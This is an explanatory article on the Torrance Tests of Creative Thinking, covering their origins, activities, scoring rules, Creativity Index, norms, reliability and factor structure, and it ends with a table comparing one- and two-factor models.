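# The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking: scores, norms, validity and their use on AI systems

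## What the Torrance Tests are and what they were made for

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT) are a pair of tests, one in words and one in drawings, in which people produce as many ideas as they can from a simple prompt. The American psychologist E. Paul Torrance (1915–2003) published them in 1966. A scorer counts the ideas, judges how varied, rare and detailed they are, and compares the results with those of earlier test-takers. Schools in the United States use the tests mainly to help choose pupils for gifted programmes, and psychologists use them in research on creativity. Researchers have also given them to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and answer written prompts.

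The tests mostly measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different answers to a question that has no single right one. An example is thinking of ways to cross a river without a bridge. Its opposite is convergent thinking, which ends in one correct answer, such as how long a bridge over the river must be.

### From difficult pupils to a published test

Torrance became interested in creativity as a schoolteacher. In the 1930s and 1940s he taught and counselled in rural Georgia, where many of his pupils had been sent to boarding school by their families because of their off-beat ideas (Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022, *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*). Broadley's 1943 book *Square Pegs in Square Holes* gave him a way to think about these pupils. Broadley compared some children to wild colts whose energy needs direction, and described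 an existing test of creative imagination. Torrance also noticed that many of the most difficult pupils later did well in politics, business, the military and the arts (Hébert, Cramond and colleagues, 2002, *E. Paul Torrance*).

Torrance drew a second set of cases from his research for the Air Force's survival training programme. Gray (2024) notes in *The Father of Creativity* that Torrance described the "jet ace", a pilot who had shot down several enemy planes, as independent, committed and willing to take risks, which was also how he described a creative person.

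Torrance and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota turned these interests into a battery for schoolchildren in the late 1950s, the Minnesota Tests of Creative Thinking. One early result explains much of its later appeal to schools. In *Creativity in the Classroom*, Torrance (1977) concluded from school populations he tested in 1958 and 1959 that a school that called the top 20 percent on an intelligence test gifted would miss 70 percent of the pupils in the top 20 percent on a creativity test. The figure would be 80 percent if the two tests were unrelated, so they identified largely different children. This result alone does not show that the missed children were the creative ones.

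Some of the test materials were toys. The University of Georgia's *100 years later, Torrance's creativity still flows* (2015) describes a 1960s pilot with a stuffed monkey and a stuffed elephant, and the kit for the verbal test still contains stuffed animals. As late as 1965, nobody sold a standardised battery of creativity tests, meaning one with fixed tasks, instructions and scoring. A revised version of the Minnesota tests became the Torrance Tests in 1966.

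Torrance later explained that his goal was to develop children's creativity, "but first I had to measure that potential".

### What Torrance took from Guilford

The idea of divergent thinking came from J. P. Guilford, who used his 1950 address as president of the American Psychological Association to complain that psychologists had neglected creativity. *An Analysis of the Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking* (Kimball, 1987) describes the model of the intellect that Guilford went on to build. The model combines four kinds of content (such as images or meanings), five operations (such as memory or evaluation) and six products (such as single items, classes or systems) to give 120 mental abilities. One of the operations is divergent production, a broad search of memory that yields several possible answers. It accounts for 24 of the 120 abilities (4 × 6), and Guilford wanted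 tests for each.

Torrance adapted several of his activities from earlier tests. His unusual uses activity is based on a Guilford test in which people list uses for an everyday object such as a newspaper, and "just suppose" is based on another in which they list the consequences of a strange event. He also drew on Guilford's work for scoring. One of the drawing activities is based on a drawing completion test by Kate Franck.

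Torrance made what he called a "rather sharp" break with Guilford in how he designed his tasks. Each of Guilford's tests was meant to measure one narrow ability. Torrance (1965), in *Scientific Views of Creativity and Factors Affecting Its Growth*, explained that he had tried to make every task a small model of the creative process, involving several kinds of thinking. Such a task looks more like real creative work, but a score on it is harder to trace to any particular ability.

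Torrance chose the tasks by studying the lives of eminent creative people and running factor analyses, a statistical method for finding which scores rise and fall together. He kept tasks that differed from one another because he did not believe creative thinking was a single ability. The tasks also had to be relevant to adult creative behaviour, appeal to children and adults, suit people from kindergarten to graduate school, and let them draw on whatever experience they had.

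### The nine activities

The verbal test has six activities and takes 45 minutes of working time. The figural (drawing) test has three activities and takes 30 minutes. The examples below are invented in the style of the tests because the real items are protected.

| Activity | Minutes | What the test-taker does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbal test** | | | |
| Asking | 5 | Writes questions about a picture that the picture itself cannot settle | A woman passes a birdcage through the window of a parked bus. "Whose cage is it?" |
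| Guessing causes | 5 | Lists possible causes of the same scene | "The pet shop has flooded." |
| Guessing consequences | 5 | Lists what might follow, at once or much later | "The bird learns to imitate the horn." |
| Product improvement | 10 | Lists changes that would make a toy more fun | A wooden duck on wheels: "It leaves wet footprints." |
| Unusual uses | 10 | Lists uncommon uses for a common object | An old umbrella: "Hang it upside down to catch falling cherries." |
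| Just suppose | 10 | Lists what would follow from an improbable event | "Just suppose shadows stayed behind when people walked away." |
| **Figural test** | | | |
| Picture construction | 10 | Draws and titles a picture in which a given shape is an essential part | A shape like a bitten slice of toast becomes a cliff with a lighthouse. |
| Picture completion | 10 | Turns ten unfinished figures into pictures and titles them | A zigzag beside a dot becomes a crocodile watching a fly. |
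| Lines or circles | 10 | Turns copies of one simple figure into as many different pictures as possible | On a page of identical crosses, one becomes a kite and another a windmill. |

Each test comes in two forms, A and B, with different items of the same type. The unusual uses activity, for instance, is about cardboard boxes in Form A and tin cans in Form B. The last drawing activity has 30 pairs of lines in Form A and 36 circles in Form B. With two forms, a school can test pupils before and after a course without repeating items. The 1966 verbal test had a seventh activity, in which people asked unusual questions about an object. Later editions omit it because it made the test longer and added little information.

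Torrance had a reason for each task. He thought asking and guessing contain much of the essence of creative thinking, because a person notices what is missing and then proposes something to fill the gap. The toy task lets adults play with ideas they would not dare to voice in a more serious exercise. The unusual uses task tests whether people can set aside their fixed idea of what an object is for.

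Torrance designed the drawing activities to bring out three different tendencies. In picture construction, the test-taker gets a shape with no purpose and has to find one for it. Another activity uses unfinished figures. Torrance drew on a theory from Gestalt psychology (the study of how people perceive wholes) that an unfinished figure creates a tension, which people want to relieve by closing the figure in the quickest and most obvious way. To draw something original, the test-taker has to put up with that tension for a while. In the circles activity, each figure is already complete, so the test-taker must break it up to make something new, then come back to the next circle and see it differently.

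The instructions encourage originality. In the figural test, the examiner tells people to look for ideas that nobody else in the group will think of, and to keep adding to each idea until it tells an exciting story. The 1966 manual, which Kimball reprints, also advises examiners to avoid the word "test", create a game-like mood and invite people to have fun. The booklets are titled *Thinking Creatively with Words* and *Thinking Creatively with Pictures*. The manual says examiners should give no model answers, because examples tend to make the responses less original and sometimes fewer. The test is still timed, and the published comparison tables don't apply if the examiner changes the time limits.

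### A broad definition and narrower tasks

Torrance's definition of creativity covers much more than having ideas. In his 1965 paper, he described a process in which a person becomes sensitive to problems, gaps and missing elements, identifies the difficulty, makes guesses or forms hypotheses, tests them, perhaps modifies and retests them, and communicates the results. He thought people were motivated by the discomfort of sensing that something is incomplete, which lasts until they have told somebody what they found.

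Some of Torrance's contemporaries complained that his definition of creativity would fit any problem-solving. He answered that a short definition has to leave some distinctions implicit. Others thought it was modelled on science and didn't suit the arts, but he replied that artists and writers recognised their own work in it. The psychologist Ausubel argued that creativity is in essence a rarer and more specialised capacity than a set of general abilities and traits. Torrance conceded part of this, writing that a high degree of the abilities in his tests "does not guarantee that the possessor will behave in a highly creative manner", though he believed it improves the chances.

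The tasks cover the first half of the definition well. The asking activity requires test-takers to sense what is missing, and the two guessing activities require them to form hypotheses. But they never have to find out whether a guess is true, drop a bad idea or repair a promising one, and the examiner sets every problem in advance. Test-takers communicate their ideas only through written lists, drawings and titles. Alabbasi and colleagues object to the view that the TTCT measure only divergent thinking, because scorers also look for qualities such as humour and storytelling in the drawings. That argument holds for the figural test, but scorers of the verbal test record only the number, variety and rarity of the ideas, which are the standard measures of divergent thinking.

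Torrance described the tests as only "one useful basis" for teaching different children differently. He also recommended checklists of activities and achievements, life-history questionnaires and close attention to what pupils do in class. He wrote that teachers need not depend on tests to find creative potential. He compared the task to finding good jumpers, which requires giving people an occasion to jump rather than watching how high they happen to jump in ordinary life. A test gives pupils an occasion to show their creative potential, and so does a well-designed lesson. He thought creative achievement also requires motivation, skill and opportunity, which the scores do not measure.

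### Who uses the tests now

Scholastic Testing Service (STS), an American company, publishes the TTCT and describes them as the most widely used tests of their kind. It offers the figural test from kindergarten to adulthood, the verbal test from first grade up, and a 15-minute version for adults. Teachers can give the tests using only the manual, but scoring takes training. Schools without a trained scorer can send the booklets to STS.

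American schools use the Torrance Tests mainly to select pupils for gifted programmes. By 1977 New Mexico and Illinois had approved the tests for choosing pupils for state-supported programmes. In a more recent national survey cited by Alabbasi and colleagues, 31 of 44 participating states counted creativity among their criteria for giftedness, although a state can do so without using the Torrance Tests. Schools use the tests partly in the hope of finding able children whom intelligence and achievement tests overlook, which depends on the Torrance Tests working equally well for different groups of children.

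The score is often one of several pieces of information about a pupil. *Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, a guidance page from Alaska's Fairbanks North Star Borough School District, provides for using the tests in grades three to eight to gather information about a pupil's creativity. A third-grader takes them only after a reasoning test, and only if staff still need more information to decide on a place in the district's Extended Learning Program. This is close to the supporting role Torrance intended.

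The tests are used in research as well as in classrooms. By 2002, Hébert and colleagues had counted translations into more than 32 languages and more than 2,000 studies that used the tests.

### Five terms for reading a score

A construct is the unobserved trait or ability that a test is meant to measure. A doctor, for example, infers physical fitness from a patient's resting pulse or the time the patient takes to climb the stairs. Creative potential is also a construct, and testers infer it from responses such as a list of uses for an umbrella.

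Reliability is how consistent a score is across scorers, occasions and forms of the test. A bathroom scale is reliable if it gives the same weight when someone steps off and right back on.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a test score. A high mark on a written driving test is good evidence that a learner knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that the learner can park. It therefore makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what it is valid for.

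A raw count of 23 ideas means little unless we know how many ideas other people produce. Scorers therefore compare each new test-taker with a norm group, the people who took the test earlier. A nurse does the same with a growth chart, comparing a child's height with the heights of children of the same age measured years earlier.

The result of such a comparison is usually a percentile rank, the percentage of the norm group with lower scores. A child at the 70th percentile for height is taller than 70 percent of the children measured to make the chart. Similarly, a pupil at the 70th percentile on the TTCT scored higher than 70 percent of the norm group. This is easy to confuse with getting 70 percent of the answers right.

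## How answers become scores

A scorer has to turn the answers in a test booklet into numbers before anyone can look up a percentile rank. The scorer goes through the answers one at a time and first decides whether each one counts.

### Scoring a list of ideas

Suppose a test-taker lists five unusual uses for an old umbrella. The table shows how a scorer would treat them, based on a list of common answers invented for this example.

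| Answer | Relevant? | Category | On the list of common answers? | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Catch falling cherries." | Yes | Container | No | 1 |
| "Hold tennis balls." | Yes | Container | Yes | 0 |
| "Keep the rain off a picnic." | Yes | Shelter | Yes | 0 |
| "Knit with the spokes." | Yes | Tool | No | 1 |
| "My aunt lives by the sea." | No | – | – | – |

This test-taker scores 4 for fluency, 3 for flexibility and 2 for originality.

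Fluency is the number of relevant ideas. Alabbasi and colleagues call it the "gatekeeper" because an irrelevant answer earns no points for anything else. Flexibility is the number of different categories the ideas fall into, which the scorer looks up in the manual. The tennis balls add nothing to flexibility here because the cherries already count under containers.

In the Torrance Tests, originality is the number of ideas that are statistically rare among earlier test-takers. The scorer gives a relevant idea 0 if it is on the manual's list of common answers and 1 if it isn't, regardless of how clever it is. The scorer then adds up the points from all six verbal activities.

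Scorers used to give rarer answers more points. Under the older rules that Kimball followed, an answer earned no points if its frequency was above 5 percent, one point if it was between 2 and 5 percent, and two points if it was below 2 percent. Today a slightly unusual idea and a completely new one each earn one point.

A low flexibility score may reflect rigid habits of thought, limited knowledge or experience, or low motivation, according to the *Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking Interpretive Manual* (Torrance, 2018). The manual also cautions that very high flexibility compared with fluency may point to someone who jumps between approaches without developing any of them.

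### Many ideas or mostly rare ones

Originality is a count of rare ideas, so it tends to rise with the total number of ideas. Suppose test-taker A gives 10 ideas, 6 of them rare, and test-taker B gives 40, 16 of them rare. B scores 16 for originality and A scores only 6, although 60 percent of A's ideas are rare and only 40 percent of B's. Flexibility scores also tend to rise with the number of ideas, and psychologists call this effect on both scores the fluency confound.

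Whether B deserves the higher score depends on what we want to know. B produced ten more rare ideas than A, so someone who needs many unusual ideas should ask B. A looks better if we want to know how unusual a person's typical idea is.

Scoring people by the share of their ideas that are rare would put A ahead, but it would also reward stopping early. Someone who wrote a single rare idea and then stopped would score 100 percent and beat both A and B. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* describes another option, which is to average how common a person's ideas are. These scores are awkward to read because the most original people get the lowest numbers.

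Torrance kept the count and advised schools to read originality alongside fluency. In the sample verbal report in his manual, a student gave 165 relevant ideas across the test, and 131 of them (79 percent) earned an originality point. Such a large share is possible because the lists contain only common answers, and any other relevant answer counts as rare.

### Scoring drawings

A drawing counts towards fluency if the scorer can recognise what it shows and the test-taker has used the printed figure in it. If a drawing is hard to identify, Alabbasi and colleagues recommend asking another scorer or the person who drew it. Duplicates and abstract doodles don't count, according to *A Deeper Dive into the Measurement Invariance of the Torrance Test* (Yoojoong Kim, 2025). Picture construction has no fluency score because each person draws only one picture.

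Originality is scored as in the verbal test, except that test-takers earn bonus points for combining two or more of the printed figures into one picture.

The scorer also assesses elaboration, the amount of detail added to an idea. A picture of a door needs a door and a knob, and anything more, such as a carved pattern, counts as elaboration. Because people can disagree about what is basic, the scoring guide groups the counts into bands. Yörük (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, gives the bands for picture construction: 0 to 5 added details earn one point, 6 to 12 earn two, and the scale continues up to six points for more than 33.

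### The 1984 revision

The drawing test also had a flexibility score until the 1984 revision, when Torrance dropped it because it correlated so closely with fluency that it added little. He kept the score in the verbal test, where fluency also confounds it.

Torrance added two scores. One is abstractness of titles, which runs from 0 to 3 for each title in the first two activities. For a drawing of a crocodile watching a fly, the title "Crocodile" might earn 0 and "The Patience of the Hungry" might earn 3. He thought a good title showed that a person could pick out what mattered in a picture and help others see more in it.

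The other new score is resistance to premature closure, meaning the ability to put off the quickest way of completing something. It applies only to the ten unfinished figures in picture completion. According to Yoojoong Kim, a test-taker gets 0 for closing the figure completely or using it as the whole answer, 2 for leaving it open or closing it only incidentally, and 1 for anything in between.

In a 1979 article quoted by Alabbasi and colleagues, Torrance argued for measuring closure because original ideas are unlikely to incubate once people jump to a conclusion. Incubation is the stage when someone has stopped consciously working on a problem but may still be making progress on it. The closure measure turns the Gestalt idea behind the task into a score. However, a pencil line is limited evidence of an open mind, since a child may leave a shape open for other reasons.

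The third addition was a checklist of thirteen creative strengths, with which Torrance hoped to widen the test beyond divergent thinking.

| Creative strength | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|
| Emotional expressiveness | Feelings in the drawings, titles or characters' speech |
| Storytelling articulateness | Enough setting and detail to tell a clear story |
| Movement or action | Figures that run, fall, dance or otherwise move |
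| Expressiveness of titles | Titles that add something the picture alone does not convey |
| Synthesis of incomplete figures | Two or more unfinished figures joined in one picture |
| Synthesis of lines or circles | Two or more sets of lines, or circles, joined in one picture |
| Unusual visualisation | Objects seen in a new way, such as from above or at an angle |
| Internal visualisation | The inside or inner workings of something |
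| Extending or breaking boundaries | Ideas that go beyond the limits of the printed figure |
| Humour | Surprise, incongruity or odd combinations |
| Richness of imagery | Strong, sharp and distinct images |
| Colourfulness of imagery | Images that excite the senses |
| Fantasy | Figures from myths, fairy tales or science fiction |

A strength earns one point if it appears once or twice in the booklet and usually two if it appears three or more times. The scorer does not compare the result with a norm group. Torrance cautioned that a blank means only that these drawings contain no evidence of the strength, which the person may still have.

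Some features of an answer count twice. A test-taker who joins two unfinished figures earns bonus points for originality and also gets credit for synthesis. A good title can count towards both abstractness and expressiveness.

### The Creativity Index

The scorer converts each raw total into a standard score, which shows how that total compares with those of a norm group of the same grade or age. Raw totals are on different scales, so it would not make sense to average 16 points for closure with 12 for elaboration. Standard scores on the Torrance Tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. About two-thirds of the norm group score between 80 and 120, and a score of 120 is at about the 84th percentile.

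The Creativity Index is the average of the five standard scores on the figural test plus the points for creative strengths. Suppose a pupil has these standard scores:

- Fluency: 110
- Originality: 120
- Elaboration: 105
- Abstractness of titles: 95
- Resistance to premature closure: 115

The five standard scores add up to 545, so their average is 109. If the pupil shows five strengths repeatedly and two occasionally, the checklist adds 12 points (5 × 2 + 2 × 1). The Creativity Index is then 109 + 12 = 121.

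An index of 121 is less than 21 points above the average index, because strength points can only raise the index and other people earn them too. In the sample figural report in the 2018 manual, a student has an average score of 115 and 18 strength points, for an index of 133. On a normal scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, 133 would be at about the 95th percentile, but the report puts it at the 89th. Schools therefore need the separate index table that STS provides in its norms manual.

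In the same report, the student's standard scores for fluency and originality are within five points of the average. Her high index comes mostly from her titles, with a standard score of 138, and from her creative strengths. Someone with many rare ideas and plain titles could get the same index, so the index alone is not enough to tell where a student is strong. Her percentile also depends on the comparison group. Her average of 115 is at about the 85th percentile nationally but only at the 60th among students in the same grade at her school.

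Torrance warned in the original tests against reducing the results to one score. But the 2018 manual describes the index as "perhaps the best measure" of a person's overall level of creativity, and schools often use it to select pupils. Yoojoong Kim reports that a pupil in Georgia meets the creativity standard for gifted services with an index at or above the 90th percentile, usually a score of around 125. The index is convenient for such decisions, but a teacher can learn little from it about what to work on with a particular pupil.

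Adding up points also assumes that they are equally hard to earn. Yörük tested this with 157 second-graders in Turkey, using Rasch analysis, which estimates each item's difficulty and each person's ability from the pattern of answers. The figures were equally difficult for only three of the eighteen qualities on the figural test: elaboration, internal visualisation and humour. Points for originality, then, were easier to earn on some figures than on others.

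The steps on the scale for titles were also uneven, so moving from 1 to 2 took a different increase in ability than moving from 2 to 3. The results come from one age group in one country, and some of the children had 15 extra minutes to finish. Yörük also had to score elaboration by a different rule, because the official one gives a single score for a whole activity. Still, two children with equal totals may have done tasks of unequal difficulty, especially if they left different figures blank.

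### Rare among whom, and when?

On the Torrance Tests, an original idea is one that was rare in a particular sample of people at a particular time, rather than one that a person came up with independently, as in everyday use. The lists that Kimball used came from the answers of 500 students, from kindergarten to college.

A fixed list saves scorers from tallying everyone's answers and keeps a pupil's score from depending on who else takes the test. Without such a list, researchers have to work out rarity from their own sample, and the result depends on the sample's size. In the example in *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, an idea that one person in a sample of 143 gives has a frequency of 0.7 percent and counts as unique. In a sample ten times larger, several other people might well give it too.

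The disadvantage is that lists become outdated. Suppose that in 1984 many children turned a pair of parallel lines into a cassette and few turned them into a mobile phone. A scorer using the 1984 list today would give a point for originality to every child who drew a phone, but not to the rare child who drew a cassette.

Alabbasi and colleagues say that the publisher renews the norms every ten years to account for changes between generations. If drawings of phones raise everybody's originality score by a point, new norms will correct for the higher average, but they won't distinguish a child who drew a phone from one who drew something unusual. To do that, the publisher has to update the list of common answers. The psychologist Kyung Hee Kim found that the 1998 edition still used the lists from 1984.

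The publisher has updated the lists of common answers since then. Acar, Branch and colleagues (2021) compared old and updated lists for the figural test. The updated lists probably came with the 2017 edition, the latest at the time. The researchers collected answers from mostly African American college students, 464 for Form A and 493 for Form B, and listed the answers common in this group. They then scored 193 booklets with both these lists and the published ones.

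The updated lists matched the students' answers better than the old ones did, at least when the researchers used a 3 percent cut-off for the activity with lines or circles. The improvement was larger for Form A than for Form B, and larger for picture completion than for the other two activities.

This is some evidence that an answer can be common in one group and rare on a national list, but Acar and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining mismatches came from cultural differences or from the way the publisher had updated the lists. A comparison with students from other backgrounds who answered the same items in the same years would help separate the two. The question matters for selection because a child could lose points for an idea that is unusual among their peers, or gain points for one that all of them would give.

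Kimball had studied a similar problem by giving the tests to a narrower group, 120 interior design students in Oklahoma. She scored five activities twice, once with the published lists from 1966 and 1974 and once with lists made from the students' own answers. The two methods ranked the students similarly, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but the averages changed much more. The average originality score rose from 20.5 to 34.3 for unusual uses and fell from 7.9 to 6.1 for picture completion.

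Kimball concluded that the old lists were still valid for these students. The high correlations support this less than they appear to, because a student who wrote many ideas would tend to score well with either list, and agreement was lowest in picture completion, which allows at most ten answers.

Her way of measuring rarity may also explain part of the rise in the averages. She divided the number of times an answer appeared by the total number of answers, not by the number of students. "Take a bath" appeared 16 times among 1,300 guesses about consequences, or 1.2 percent, which was rare enough for the full two points. But if each of those 16 came from a different student, about 13 percent of the group had thought of it.

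### Three hard cases

The Torrance scorer checks only that an answer is relevant. Frying eggs in an umbrella would melt the fabric, but it is still a use for an umbrella, so if it is not on the list of common answers, it earns as much as a rare idea that would work. Many definitions of creativity would exclude such an answer. One that Kimball quotes, from the psychologist Teresa Amabile, requires a creative response to be both novel and "appropriate, useful, correct or valuable".

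This leniency has some justification. The tests encourage people to play with ideas, and scorers would have to use more personal judgement if they also ruled on usefulness. Some tasks, such as guessing what would happen if shadows stayed behind when people walked away, also have no obvious standard of usefulness. But the leniency means that the originality score cannot separate inventive people from those who are merely willing to write down anything.

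A good idea can also score 0 for originality because it is common. Suppose a child who has never seen anyone grow seedlings in an eggshell thinks of it during the test. If the idea is on the list of common answers, the child gets 0, even though they may have done exactly the kind of thinking Torrance wanted to find. The scorer sees only the answer and how often other people gave it. Alabbasi and colleagues give a simple example from the drawing test, in which a pupil turns an unfinished figure into a flower and gets a point for fluency but none for originality because flowers are common for that figure.

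Finally, a test-taker may write down an unusual use remembered from a magazine. The instructions for the unusual uses task, which Kimball reprints, ask people not to limit themselves to uses they have "seen or heard about", but the scorer cannot tell whether a use is borrowed. A borrowed use earns a point if it is missing from the list, so thousands of people who read the same magazine could all earn that point until the publisher updates the list.

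## How consistent the scores are and how many abilities they reflect

Psychologists express a test's reliability as a coefficient that usually runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions. The Torrance Tests have separate coefficients for consistency across scorers, items and occasions. The coefficients are high for trained scorers but vary much more for repeated testing.

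### Scorers, items and occasions

Trained scorers put booklets in nearly the same order, with correlations above .90 between the publisher's scorers. For the figural test, Yoojoong Kim gives ranges of .96 to .99 for fluency and .90 to .99 for originality, elaboration and resistance to premature closure. But a correlation does not show whether one scorer is more generous than another. If one scorer gave every pupil five extra points, the correlation would stay the same, but some pupils near a cut-off would pass only because of who scored their booklet.

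Scorers outside the company can also agree well. Yörük and a second certified scorer marked a tenth of the Turkish booklets, and the correlations between their scores ranged from .84 to 1.00 across the qualities on the figural test. But Alabbasi and colleagues also cite a study of 35 Turkish scorers in which Yarbrough warned that ambiguous answers, scorers' cultural backgrounds and a poor grasp of the categories can make scores less consistent.

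Internal consistency is the degree to which different parts of a test rank people in the same way. For the Creativity Index, the publisher's estimates run from .89 to .94. In her 2006 review *Can We Trust Creativity Tests?*, Kyung Hee Kim describes the unusual method behind them, a formula called Kuder-Richardson 21:

reliability = k/(k − 1) × [1 − M(k − M)/(k × s²)]

Here k is the number of items, M is the average total score and s is the standard deviation. The formula suits a test with a fixed number of equally difficult items, each either right or wrong. The Creativity Index has no fixed number of items, so the publisher used the score at the 99th percentile as k.

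This makes the result hard to interpret, because the reliability coefficient then depends on the units of the scores, which it should not. Suppose the average index is 100, the standard deviation is 20 and the 99th percentile is 150. The formula gives a reliability of .92. If we halve every score, the three numbers become 50, 10 and 75, and the formula gives .84, although the pupils' standing relative to each other has not changed. The formula also assumes that the items are equally difficult, and Yörük found that most of the qualities on the figural test do not meet that condition.

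The publisher's 2016 reliability figures are similar (.87 to .97), but Yörük's estimates for single scores vary far more. Yörük used Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of internal consistency, and found .90 for abstractness of titles, .85 for elaboration, .71 for fluency, .68 for closure and .51 for originality. Two of the creative strengths were very low, at .36 for internal visualisation and .26 for unusual visualisation.

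Some of these values are low partly because of how Yörük ran the study. The analysis covered only the first six of the 30 pairs of lines and left out 36 children who had skipped items. The remaining children averaged 15.2 out of a possible 17 fluency points, so they hardly differed in fluency, and the test could not rank them consistently on it.

In Kyung Hee Kim's review, correlations between scores from two sittings of the test range from .50 to .93. This range is hard to interpret without knowing the test-takers' ages and the time between sittings. Breit et al. (2024) pooled 205 longitudinal studies of cognitive abilities in general, with 87,408 participants. For 20-year-olds tested five years apart, the average correlation was .76. Correlations were low in preschool children, rose quickly with age during childhood and fell as the interval grew. A correlation of .50 would therefore be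 less worrying for five-year-olds retested after several years than for adults retested after two weeks.

### Motivation on the day

Torrance attributed the low coefficients to changes in motivation, which he thought affected creative thinking. On this view, a child who is bored at the first test but interested a month later is thinking more creatively the second time, and the higher score reflects a real change.

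Research on how examiners present the tasks provides some support for this. In experiments with similar tests, people usually produce fewer ideas but more original ones when the experimenter tells them to be creative. Alabbasi and colleagues recommend warm-up exercises before creative work and cite experiments on them going back to 1973. If these exercises work, a class tested just after brainstorming has an advantage over one tested just after a spelling test.

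The evidence for presenting the test as a game is weaker. Torrance's manual advises examiners to do so, and other psychologists of the 1960s also argued that children think less freely when they expect a grade. But in 1980 John Hattie recommended ordinary test conditions, after comparing game-like and test-like conditions in an experiment with schoolchildren. Ordinary test conditions are also easier for different examiners to reproduce than a playful mood.

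Torrance's explanation may well be right, but it doesn't help a school that tests each child once and then decides on a place in a gifted programme. The school wants to know what the child can usually do, so it has to treat any effect of how the child felt that morning as error.

### A pupil near the cut-off

Reliability coefficients are easier to judge when we convert them into a standard error of measurement, which is expressed in score points. This is the typical distance between a pupil's score on one occasion and the average the pupil would get over many occasions. It equals the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 1 minus the reliability.

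If the standard deviation is 20 and the reliability is .90, the standard error of measurement is 20 × √(1 − .90), or 6.3 points. About 95 percent of a pupil's scores would then fall within 12 points of the pupil's long-run average (1.96 × 6.3). If the reliability is .50, the standard error is 14.1 points, and about 95 percent of the scores would fall within 28 points of the average.

Reliability matters a good deal at Georgia's cut-off, an index of around 125. With a reliability of .90, a pupil whose long-run average is 120 would still reach 125 about one time in five, and a pupil whose average is 130 would miss it just as often. With a reliability of .50, each error would happen more than a third of the time. These figures are approximate because they assume a standard deviation of 20, and the index, which combines five scores with bonus points, may have a different one.

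The labels on a report can also change by chance. Alabbasi and colleagues list six, from "weak" to "very strong", and "average" covers only the 41st to the 60th percentile. With a reliability of .90, a pupil who is exactly average could score anywhere from 88 to 112, or roughly the 27th to the 73rd percentile, so the report might describe the same pupil as below average or above average.

A school can reduce the error by testing a pupil on two days, once with each form, and averaging the results. In the worse of the two cases above, this would narrow the band from 28 points either way to about 20. It would also double the cost of testing and scoring. More cheaply, the school can look at other evidence for pupils who score just below the cutoff.

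### Is originality just fluency again?

Scores may be consistent and still not measure separate abilities. Test-taker B beat A on originality by giving more ideas, and the correlations clearly reflect this fluency confound. Correlations among fluency, flexibility and originality range from .74 to .80. In data from Kyung Hee Kim and Bonnie Cramond, fluency and originality correlated at .844, so fluency accounted for 71 percent (.844 squared) of the variance in originality scores.

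A correlation that high could arise even if all pupils were equally original. Suppose that each idea has a 60 percent chance of being rare, whichever pupil writes it, and that pupils give an average of 20 ideas with a standard deviation of 6. Their originality scores would differ only because some pupils wrote more ideas and some, by chance, had a larger share of rare ones. Fluency and originality would still correlate at about .85.

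In 1979 the psychologist Dennis Hocevar argued that tests of originality in general mostly measured fluency, and that their scores had little consistency left once he had statistically removed the effect of fluency. Yörük's low alpha for originality fits this argument, because it comes from children who had nearly all completed the same number of figures. However, Yörük had to use the American list of common answers to judge how rare the Turkish children's drawings were, which may also have made the originality scores less consistent.

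Defenders of the count reply that having more ideas leads to more original ones. Obvious answers tend to come first, so someone who keeps going is more likely to reach unusual ones. If so, fluency is one cause of originality, and a scorer who removes fluency's effect also removes part of what Torrance wanted to measure.

Both explanations predict a high correlation, so the correlation alone cannot distinguish between them. In a study of 477 adults that Yörük describes, the psychologist Selcuk Acar found that the correlation between fluency and originality fell when he left out the activity with repeated lines. That activity presents the same figure 30 times, so a fast worker can earn many points on both scores. Picture completion has ten different figures, which limits people to ten ideas. So at least part of the overlap comes from the test's format, and a different format would reduce it.

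### Three ways to correct for fluency

The simplest correction is to score the share of ideas that are rare. This rewards people who stop early and gives very unstable results for short lists. Someone with two ideas can only score 0, 50 or 100 percent, so one answer can move them from the bottom of the class to the middle.

Another approach is to score the same number of ideas for everybody. The examiner can ask for exactly five ideas, or the scorer can take the first five on each list. This removes the advantage of a long list, but the first five are likely to include the most obvious ideas, and the scorer needs a rule for people who give fewer than five. The method also discards the later ideas that persistent people worked to produce.

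Researchers can also ask people to choose their best two ideas and have judges rate only those. This method is closer to creative work outside the laboratory, where an inventor builds one of many possible devices. But it requires several judges, whose tastes may differ, and it penalises people who have excellent ideas but don't recognise them. Fluency also still has some effect on the scores, since the best two of 40 ideas tend to be better than the best two of 10.

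The publisher's norms don't cover scores from any of these methods, so a school that wants to compare its results with the norm group's has to use Torrance's count and accept the confound.

### One factor or two

The same problem appears on a larger scale when researchers ask how many abilities all the scores reflect. They use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together.

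Early studies by Heausler and Thompson (1988) and Clapham (1998) found a single general factor in the figural test. Yoojoong Kim attributes this mainly to fluency's high correlations with originality and flexibility, especially in the older versions. When three of the scores are nearly the same count, we would expect one factor to explain most of the differences between people.

Later researchers worked mostly with the five current scores and found two factors. They named the factors after a theory by Michael Kirton, in which adaptors try to do things better and innovators try to do things differently. The innovative factor consists of fluency and originality, and the adaptive factor consists of elaboration and abstractness of titles. Trained scorers had also noticed that some people did well on the first pair of scores and others did well on the second.

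Researchers disagree about what resistance to premature closure reflects. Leaving a figure open might help a person find an unusual idea, or it might reflect the patience that also goes into details and titles. To compare these explanations, Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2018), in *The Factor Structure of the Figural Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, tested four models on 33 combined sets of correlations from 6,982 people. Yoojoong Kim tested the same models on 379 American pupils in grades three to five. The table gives the chi-square for each model, which measures how far its predicted correlations are from the real ones. Lower values are better, but they also depend on the number of people, so they can be compared only within a column.

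| Model | Said-Metwaly and colleagues | Yoojoong Kim |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 48.6 | 107.2 |
| Two factors, closure in the innovative one | 43.1 | 6.0 |
| Two factors, closure in both | 11.5 | 0.04 |
| Two factors, closure in the adaptive one | 12.0 | 58.5 |

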